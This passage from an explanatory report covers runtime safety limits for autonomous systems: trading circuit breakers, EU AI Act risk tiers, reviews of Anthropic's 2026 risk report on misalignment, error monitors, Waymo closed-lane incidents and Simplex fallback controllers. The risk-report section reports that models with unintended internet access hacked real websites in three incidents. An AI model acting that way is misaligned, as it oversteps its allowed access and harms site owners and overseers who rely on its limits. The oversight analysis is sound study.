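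Evidence of the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan's stock exchange, where a share could move by at most 7% a day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. This may be because Spanish traders could still trade in the auction, so they had less reason to hurry.

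China's two days fit the theory, since the index fell more than twice as fast per minute after the pause on January 7 as before it. But the speed could also be explained by bad news, because China's central bank had set a weaker reference rate for the currency that morning and traders had 15 minutes to think about it during the pause. Either way, the design probably made things worse, because a further fall of two percentage points after trading resumed would stop anyone from selling until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second only causes another short pause.

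A designer who wants to avoid a magnet effect should therefore leave a wide gap between thresholds and make the first response mild. Keeping the threshold secret would also remove the reason to hurry, but then outsiders could not check whether the authorities had applied it.

### Risk tiers for AI models

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The risk must be large enough to significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the models. The term is broader than correlated failure, because one model could cause such harm without many parts failing together. The two overlap when thousands of companies use the same model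 and a single fault reaches them all.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer has to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable:

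1. It defines "systemic risk tiers" that it can measure. These depend on what a model is able to do, and may also take account of how it tends to behave.
2. It includes at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and estimates when its models will go beyond the highest tier reached so far.
3. It explains which safeguards make the risk acceptable at each tier, and adds a safety margin because tests may underestimate a model.
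4. It compares the model with these criteria and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

As an invented example, a developer might set a tier for cyberattacks at the point where a model breaks into a well-defended test network in half of its attempts. To leave a safety margin, the developer would apply stricter safeguards from 40%. If a new model succeeded in 45% of its attempts, the developer could not release it with the old safeguards and argue afterwards that it was still below 50%.

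The developer writes the tiers itself, much as a manufacturer chooses the risk limit under the EU's rules for automated vehicles. The Commission's AI Office reviews them, and from August 2026 the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How such limits worked in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a signatory of the Code, also publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. They show how hard it is to apply a limit to harm that has not yet happened. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one section deals with misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims or reasoning that its developers would object to. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the report divides the danger into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment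 that appears only in some. For each kind:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum over the three kinds, but nobody has good figures to put into the formula. The report's main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees with the equation but does not know how anyone would calculate the sum. The claims together imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it was less certain than before. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

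METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

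This matters more than the agreement about the rating, because if a model is safe only for lack of certain abilities, that reason disappears as models improve. The limit then needs a method for detecting the change, and METR doubted that Anthropic had one. Mowshowitz gives a reason for similar doubts. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

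The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, which made the reviewers less independent than an exchange's price feed. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. The review appeared more than three months after July 15, the last date the report covers.

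METR's reviews of another danger, that AI will automate AI research, show that people can disagree even about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is harder to establish than whether the S&P 500 has fallen by 7%. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's earlier conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence for it inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

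Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds for AI research and for new biological weapons since the previous report. Mowshowitz found the new wording on research acceptable but worried that the biological threshold had become too narrow. He argues that the bar for loosening a limit should be much higher when a model is about to cross that limit, and that the company should sometimes keep a limit that now seems foolish and accept the drawbacks.

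*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a broader criticism from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that Anthropic's revised policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when tests are crude and a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but it also means the limit restrains the company least when the most money is at stake.

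### Fleets, markets and models compared

| | Robotaxi fleets | US share trading | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Requests for help, stuck cars, weather | The fall in one index | Results of tests, combined with judgement |
| Speed of response | About 55 minutes in the blackout; in advance of the November storms | Almost immediate | Often weeks or months |
| Who sets the limit | Mainly the company | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
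| Who can override it | The company; state regulators can impose stricter limits | The SEC, in an emergency | The developer, by revising its policy; the AI Office can object |

The trading halt is fast because it depends on a single public number that needs no interpretation. A regulator could set a similar rule for robotaxis, requiring a company to stop new trips when the number of cars waiting for help passes a fixed level. That number is as easy to measure as a share price. The level could depend on how many cars the staff can free in, say, ten minutes, so a company that wanted a larger fleet would have to hire more people or build cars that need help less often. There should be little magnet effect, since the prospect of a taxi company suspending its service does not make a blackout worse.

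Copying the trading halt for AI models would be much harder. *Assured autonomy* proposes that a system should receive more autonomy only when there is a measurable signal, an action chosen beforehand and a named person responsible for escalation. A developer can easily write down the action and the name, but METR's reviews suggest the signal is still poor. Until it improves, it makes sense to rely on wide safety margins and outside reviewers who see the evidence early and can publish without permission.

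A fixed limit also needs a way to be corrected if it was set wrongly. China's regulator was probably right to suspend a circuit breaker that was closing the market within half an hour of the opening. The regulator was responsible for the whole market and acted in public. When a company loosens its own limit just before releasing a product, outsiders have much less reason to assume that the limit was wrong.

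## Detecting that conditions have changed

A machine can give up control in time only if its monitor detects that conditions have changed. Different monitors track different things, and each misses problems that another might detect.

### What a monitor can watch

An ODD monitor compares measurements with the written list of permitted conditions. It can check rain, speed or an aircraft's position against fixed limits, often with sensors that the machine-learning model does not use. Dario and colleagues point out that such rules are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify. But the monitor misses anything the list does not cover, such as a sofa in the road, and the model's failures in permitted conditions.

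An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether inputs resemble the model's training data. A simple version measures properties such as brightness and raises an alarm when one falls outside the usual range. It may detect a dirty lens but not an unfamiliar sofa, which hardly changes an image's brightness. It also misses errors on inputs that resemble the training data, and it raises alarms about unusual inputs that the model would have handled well.

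An error monitor counts errors or near misses, whatever their cause. It measures what people care about, but it reacts only after something has gone wrong and someone has found out. When nobody can identify errors as they happen, an engineer can look for signs of them inside the model, which Dario and colleagues call out-of-model-scope monitoring. The monitor might compare the model's internal values with those recorded during correct decisions, or check whether a detected object vanishes from one image to the next. These checks may miss mistakes that the model makes confidently.

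### The cumulative-sum test

The number of errors varies by chance even when nothing has changed, so an error monitor has to distinguish bad luck from a higher error rate. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to do this, the cumulative-sum test, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). Suppose a system normally makes errors in 1% of its decisions, and an engineer wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. The test keeps a running score:

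1. Start the score at 0.
2. After each error, add ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, because an error is three times as likely at the higher rate.
3. After each correct decision, add ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.0204, because a correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. If the score falls below 0, reset it to 0, so that a long good record cannot hide a later change.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

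While the error rate is 1%, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to 0. At 3%, it rises on average by:

0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0132 per decision

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. Gary Lorden showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that setting h to ln(A) keeps false alarms at least A decisions apart on average. For one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, h is ln(10,000), or 9.21, and the delay is about:

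ln(10,000) / 0.0132 ≈ 700 decisions

At an error rate of 3%, the system makes some 21 errors in that time. The same formula gives these results for other settings:

| Average gap between false alarms (at least) | New error rate | Delay in decisions | Errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 525 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 700 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 1,050 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 2,350 | 47 |
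| 10,000 | 10% | 64 | 6 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay in detecting a change. The size of the change affects the delay much more. A small rise in the error rate takes longer to detect than a large one, so it can cause more errors before the alarm.

Lorden's guarantee is conservative. In this example, false alarms at a threshold of 9.21 would actually be more than a million decisions apart. If the engineer lowered the threshold until false alarms came about every 10,000 decisions, the delay would fall to roughly 280 decisions, or eight errors.

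The engineer also has to guess the new error rate in advance. If the test is designed to detect a rate of 3% but the rate rises only to 1.5%, the score still tends to fall, and the alarm may take a very long time to sound.

### Errors too serious to count

A shop can tolerate eight bad product recommendations, or even 21. But if each error kills someone, no threshold makes the test acceptable, because even the most sensitive setting, an alarm after every error, raises its first alarm only after someone has died.

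Rare errors also take a long time to accumulate. Suppose a fleet's death rate triples from the European example of one per ten million hours. If the engineer uses the tighter version of the test above, which allows one false alarm per 100 deaths at the normal rate, the alarm sounds after about eight deaths, or about 27 million hours of driving at the tripled rate.

For catastrophic errors, a monitor therefore has to react to something that precedes the harm. Near misses are one option because they are more common. If a fleet brakes hard a thousand times for every fatal crash, and both rates triple together, the same test applied to hard braking would raise an alarm after about 27,000 hours instead of 27 million.

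Monitoring hard braking to detect a rise in deaths works only if the two rates rise together. A car brakes hard when it detects a pedestrian late, but it doesn't brake for one it never detects, so a fault that makes the software miss pedestrians could reduce hard braking while increasing deaths. Engineers can count near misses with an independent sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures how close the car came to people, but that sensor has blind spots too.

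### When the truth arrives late

Often nobody knows at the time whether a decision was an error. A bank may not learn that it let a fraudulent payment through until the customer complains. Researchers call the correct answer a "label", and late labels delay every test that depends on them.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed a method for this situation in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2022). They wanted an alarm for changes that make a model worse, and none for harmless changes in its inputs. They also wanted to let people check the results as often as they liked. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, someone who checks every day will sooner or later see a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a "confidence sequence" instead, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability. The method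 works as follows:

1. Before deployment, use labelled test data to calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's normal error rate.
2. Choose how large an increase, ε, is tolerable.
3. As labels arrive during operation, update a lower bound, L(t), on the error rate in service. (This L(t) is a statistical bound, not the risk limit L.)
4. Raise an alarm when L(t) > U + ε.

If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a preset level, such as 5%. This guarantee holds even if labels arrive late or in batches, provided the labelled cases are representative. They may not be in lending, for example, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

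The method cannot make the labels arrive sooner. Suppose a bank's filter checks 1,000 payments a day, customers report errors after 60 days, and the filter's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The filter makes 60,000 decisions before the first label from the new period arrives, including about 1,800 errors, 1,200 more than usual. The cumulative-sum test would then need about 700 labels, which is less than a day's worth, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for customers' reports.

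An average over the whole deployment also reflects a late change slowly. If the filter has made 100,000 decisions at an error rate of 1% before the rate rises to 3%, the average passes 1.5% only after about 33,000 more. *Reducing Sequential Change Detection to Sequential Estimation* (Shubhanshu Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that starts a new confidence sequence at every step and raises an alarm when no single error rate fits all of them. If each sequence has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, false alarms are at least 10,000 steps apart on average. Unlike the cumulative-sum test, this method does not require a guess at the new error rate.

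*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by Salim Amoukou and colleagues, replaces the missing labels with estimates. A second model learns from old data to predict when the first one is wrong, and the monitor tracks those predictions. In experiments with several kinds of shift, the method detected harmful changes well and kept false alarms under control. This approach removes the 60-day wait, but the second model may also fail in conditions that its training data did not cover. A bank could use the estimates as an early warning and check them against the real labels when they arrive.

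### Three monitors on a runway approach

Dario and colleagues' 2026 landing study compared an ODD monitor, an out-of-distribution monitor and an out-of-model-scope monitor on the same task, in which a small neural network had to find the runway in images made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a rectangle that did not match the true one closely enough.

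The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within a normal landing approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. It could not check the weather because the dataset had no weather information. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and number of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside that range.

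Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The study's results imply the following:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Good results rejected, as a share of all images | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 24% |

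Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught almost as many errors as the sum of their separate catches. But the three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, so rejecting as many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, and the monitors caught 48%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Most of the benefit came from the monitor that looks inside the network, while the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors hardly did better than chance.

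The out-of-distribution monitor did much better when the researchers damaged the images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught every error. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. In heavy fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71%. A moderate frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the error rate to 39%, but the out-of-distribution monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors, apparently because its four measurements changed little.

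The researchers consider the monitors unsuitable for safety-critical use because they reject too many images. A better network would probably improve the results, as would monitors that compare successive images. An aircraft can take many pictures on one approach, but this study treated each separately. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best systems can do. They are still good evidence that a monitor needs to be compared with rejecting images at random before anyone relies on it.

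### From a list of conditions to a risk estimate

An ODD monitor usually gives a yes-or-no answer, while the rule for conditional delegation also needs an estimate of the risk, r(t). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, connect the two for a car that parks itself. Their method starts with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and works back to its causes:

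1. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to the hazard, such as a failure to detect the pedestrian or to brake in time.
2. They list the conditions that affect each event. Fog, darkness and speed affect detection, while a wet surface and speed affect braking.
3. They give the conditions numerical ranges. Heavy rain, for instance, means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest grade of fog means visibility below 60 metres.
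4. They turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns each event a probability given its causes. Experts supply the first probabilities, and data from simulations can refine them.
5. While the car drives, it enters the current conditions into the network, which also takes account of the quality of the training data and the detector's own uncertainty. The network then calculates how much confidence the detector deserves.

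An invented example shows how such a calculation works. In dry weather, the detector fails in 0.1% of dangerous encounters and the brakes are too late in another 0.1%. In heavy rain, these figures are 2% and 5%. If either failure causes a collision and the two are independent in given weather, the risk in heavy rain is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

In dry weather it is about 0.2%. If the sensors indicate a 70% chance that the rain is heavy and a 30% chance that the road is dry, the estimate is 0.7 × 6.9% + 0.3 × 0.2%, or about 4.9%. The car can therefore slow down or stop before making any errors, even when the sensor readings leave the weather uncertain.

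The estimate depends on the accuracy of the fault tree and its probabilities, and it ignores any cause missing from the tree. Learning the limits from simulations can also produce strange rules. In one of the paper's examples, with the same light and sun angle, a car leaves its permitted domain above about 44 kilometres an hour but is back inside it above about 57, as long as the rain stays below 1.84 centimetres an hour. Engineers would need an explanation before accepting such a rule. The method is a clear way to build a risk estimate, and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated it in a driving simulator. However, they reported no error rates and no comparison with a simpler monitor, so there is no evidence yet that the estimate is accurate.

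### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026 because of near misses on public roads. Waymo's recall report from that month lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. The recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet. Waymo still had no final repair by November 30.

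Reports differ on when three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, gives November 5. KQED reported on November 17 that it happened the previous week, which would fit the three-car incident on November 9.

It is not publicly known whether those cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway. The DMV's spokesperson explained the order by citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment, but did not give the reason for them. The November recall report, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), refers to the software "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which fits either explanation.

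Waymo had reported both types of failure earlier in the year. In its June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo said that in April its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" signs closing freeway ramps. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The May failure looks more like a bad decision than a failure to detect the closure, although the notice does not establish that the software had identified the lanes as closed.

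The choice of monitor depends on why a car drives into a coned-off lane. If the car misses the cones, a second detector or a live list of closures from the road authority could reveal the problem. If it recognises the cones and still drives between them, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images may find nothing wrong, because cones are familiar. The car would then need a monitor that treats a closed lane as a forbidden condition and can overrule the software that plans its route.

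Waymo also has people who review incidents, and they act as an error monitor for the fleet. In April, its safety committee began meeting only after six cars had passed closure signs, one on April 11 and five on April 19. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman criticises the apparent lack of immediate action after the first event. Waiting for a pattern is hard to justify when a single incident could kill a road worker. The committee moved faster in May, when it met the day after the seven cars entered the closed lanes.

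On November 6, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and the next three incursions came three days later. Even if those incursions had not happened, three days would have been too short to show that the change had worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If they occurred independently at a constant rate, Waymo would have needed about 14 days of normal freeway service without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Waymo cannot build up that record while its cars are off the freeways, so it will need other evidence, such as simulations and closed-track tests, to persuade the DMV to let them return.

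## Switching to a simpler controller or a safe stop

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over while there is still time. Control engineers have a standard design for this, the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- The capable controller performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. Today it is often a neural network.
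- The simple controller performs less well, or merely stops the machine, but engineers can prove what it will do.
- The switch checks the machine many times a second and puts the simple controller in charge if the capable one is about to take the machine too far.

The design was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the switch, so nobody has to understand the more capable controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the design for cars and drones that use large general-purpose AI models, but it is a research agenda and does not show that the design works at that scale.

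### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller would keep the machine out of danger and bring it back to normal. A state includes speed as well as position, so a fast car may be far outside the region before it hits anything.

A controller must keep the machine within its safety limits during recovery, as well as return it to normal operation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) considers a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path along a sidewalk. A controller that always brings the robot back to the path is stable in the control engineer's sense, but it could still swing the robot into the road on the way. Engineers therefore exclude any state from which the recovery would break a safety limit.

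Let R stand for the recoverable region, and x′ for the state the machine would reach under the capable controller's next command before the switch could act again. Then:

if x′ ∈ R, the capable controller acts;
otherwise, the simple controller acts.

The test uses the predicted state because one more bad command can take a machine at the edge of R outside it, where the simple controller can no longer guarantee a rescue.

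Braking shows how much margin this takes. Suppose the simple controller does nothing but brake in a straight line. At speed v, with reaction time τ and deceleration a, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = v × τ + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. The edge of the recoverable region is 40 metres from the obstacle, because the car needs that distance to stop once the brakes are working. If the switch happens only when the car reaches that edge, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

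Even 50 metres may be too little. If the capable controller is accelerating at 2 m/s² during that half-second, the car reaches 21 metres per second and needs about 54 metres in all to stop. The switch has to allow for the worst command the capable controller could give during the reaction time, which includes any delay in detection.

### Less authority instead of none

Now suppose that fog cuts the view to 40 metres. Something might be standing just beyond it, so the car must be able to stop within that distance:

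0.5v + v² / 10 ≤ 40, so v ≤ 17.7 metres per second (approximately)

The car can therefore keep driving if it slows from 20 to about 17.7 metres per second. The limit falls to 11.9 metres per second when the car can see 20 metres ahead, and to 5 when it can see 5 metres, so its authority shrinks gradually as the fog thickens. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite similar proposals for restricted operational design domains, in which a car may, for example, continue in freezing weather at a lower speed. On a freeway, however, a car driving at 5 metres per second is itself a hazard and should leave the road.

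The recoverable region also depends on the road surface. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a car at 20 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop, and the speed limit for a 40-metre view falls to 12.9 metres per second. A single fixed region for all weather has to use this lower limit, so a trip through fog on a dry road takes over a third longer than necessary. A switch that takes the road surface into account can allow 17.7 metres per second when the road is dry. But if it classifies a wet road as dry, a car at that speed will need about 71 metres to stop, with only 40 metres of visibility.

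### Tests on a pendulum and on robots

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tried the design on two machines controlled by neural networks. One was a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. Its physics is simple enough that the researchers could calculate a recoverable region. The other was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. For the rover, they instead used a "safety envelope" of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

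One system ran the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip but kept them strictly apart, so that a crash or cyberattack on one side could not spread to the other. This separation also helps when the neural network produces an answer late, as sometimes happens. A pendulum needs timely commands to stay balanced, so the switch can treat a missed deadline like a bad command.

On both machines, the fallback prevented failures caused by the neural networks. The pendulum mainly tests the switch, because balancing it doesn't strictly require a neural network, as Nesti and colleagues note. The rover is closer to a real application, but an envelope gives a weaker guarantee than a calculated region unless someone has also shown that the rover can always stop when it reaches the envelope's boundary.

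Jäger and colleagues' 2025 delivery robot combined a controller trained by trial and error with a conventional path-following one. In simulations, it stayed safe and performed about as well as established methods. In a later paper, the group went further. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, rebuild the recoverable region as the robot drives, according to how sharply its path bends:

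1. Before the robot sets out, engineers divide the possible bends into narrow ranges, from sharp left to sharp right.
2. For each range, a program divides the robot's possible states into small patches. It keeps a patch only if the simple controller, starting anywhere in it, would stay within one metre of the path and end up close to it. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop.
3. On the move, the robot estimates which bends it could meet during a recovery. Its current region consists of the patches that are safe for all of them.

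On a gentle curve, the region doesn't have to account for hairpin turns, so it is larger than one that must cover every bend. The robot makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, and the check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most.

The researchers also used two simple controllers, a slow one with a larger region and a faster one with a smaller region. With both available, the switch let the robot drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before intervening, a small gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres with either one alone. The experiments did not compare a rebuilt region with a fixed one, so they do not show how much rebuilding the region contributes.

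In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the robot's steering commands for three seconds. It never strayed more than 0.98 metres, although the switch looked only one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. But the simulated robot behaved exactly as the calculations assumed. When the researchers injected faults into a real robot on circular tracks, the results were very different:

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Breaches of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
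|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The calculations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead compensates by making the system switch earlier, but the researchers found the right look-ahead by trial. The real robot therefore relied on a proof about an idealised robot plus a margin set by testing. The test was also small. Its 70 interventions without a breach, if independent, are compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 4%. The researchers suggest including slip and delay in the calculations, which would make the proof apply more closely to the real robot.

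In a final test, a neural network that had learned from a human operator drove the robot around an urban track three times. Apart from switches at the start and finish, the simple controllers took over about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The capable controller, here the neural network, drove nearly all the time, as it should in this design.

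### Switching back and forth

Near the edge of the region, control can switch back and forth many times a second. The simple controller brings the machine back inside, then the switch restores the capable controller, which takes the machine out again. The resulting jerky commands wear out motors and brakes. The switching can also make the machine unstable, even when each controller would be stable alone. Similarly, a child can make a swing go higher by standing and squatting at the right moments, although the swing would come to rest if the child held either posture.

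One way to prevent repeated switching between controllers is to set a stricter threshold for returning to the main controller than for leaving it. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the full range of measurement error. If a car's estimate of how far it can see may be off by 3 metres in either direction, noise alone could still switch it back and forth across a 5-metre gap, because two estimates of the same distance can differ by up to 6 metres.

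Another cure is a minimum waiting time, which engineers call dwell time. If the simple controller took over at time t₀ and the waiting time is T, the rule in the 2025 paper by Jäger and colleagues becomes:

if x′ ∈ R and t ≥ t₀ + T, the capable controller acts;
otherwise, the simple controller acts.

The wait applies only to giving authority back, because a similar delay before withdrawing it would defeat the purpose of the switch. The drawback of waiting is that the machine may recover in one second and then perform poorly for another nine. In the 2026 version, the robot instead returns control once it is well inside a central zone where, according to the mathematics, no pattern of switching can destabilise it. Making the return threshold even stricter had no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to its path, probably because its recoverable region extended well beyond that zone.

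A designer could also blend the two controllers' commands and shift the weight gradually from one to the other. This is smoother but harder to prove safe, because the commands may cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average of their commands sends the machine straight into it.

### Where a car may stop

A robot on a sidewalk can usually return to its path, but a driverless car's simple controller often has to stop the car, and where it stops matters. The international standards body ISO (2024) distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. A car that can still steer has better options than one that can only brake, and *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of stopping conditions to suit different kinds of damage.

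*The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the UN rules of June 2026 cover two kinds of automated driving system. One kind relies on a "fallback user", who must take over when the system asks, while the other needs no such person. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, adds that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain.

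The regulation specifies when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where the car should end up. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps the hazard lights. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

California and the EU use the older term "minimal risk condition". In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed proposed amendments that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of the UN rules. "Mitigated" is the more accurate word, since a stop reduces some risks and creates others. Kröger and Brettin stress that a stopped car is only in the least risky state available at the time. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*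 (2026) points out that the car is not in a "safe state" if that risk still exceeds the accepted limit.

In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car's camera fails on a freeway. If the car stops in its lane, the chance of a serious crash is 1 in 10,000 per minute, or about 1 in 500 over the 20 minutes it takes help to arrive. Driving to the shoulder without the camera takes half a minute and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious crash, plus a small risk while the car waits there. Driving to the shoulder is therefore much safer, even though a car in normal service should never accept such a risk. Because the danger of a stop depends on how long it lasts, a company can reduce it by sending help faster as well as by choosing better places to stop.

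The word "minimal" has also caused confusion about what a manufacturer owes the public. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a car can attain, given the limits of its driving system, from the condition one should expect, given only the rest of the vehicle and the road. If there is a wide shoulder and the steering works, but the software cannot pull over, stopping in the lane is the best attainable condition but falls short of the expected one. If regulators require only the attainable condition, a poorly designed system can comply by doing very little.

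The word "mitigated" does not solve this, because almost any stop mitigates some risk. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. This is a serious gap because the rules depend heavily on monitoring after approval. Other provisions partly cover it. The regulation restricts unreasonable disruption of traffic, and draft guidance would have cars respond when police or other road-safety staff tell them to move, if necessary by letting an officer drive.

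*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of these problems besides the San Francisco jams. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. The survey draws on news reports and public records of failures, so it does not show how often a stop causes problems.

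Rules for ending a stop are even less complete. Under the EU regulation, a car may leave its stopping place only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The ISO standard always requires a human to be involved in some way. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop, from flash ice to passengers interfering, and found no detailed instructions for when the cause remains. It is also unclear what a car should do after a partial failure, such as losing its backup power supply, when it could still drive slowly to a garage.

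### Hazards outside the proof

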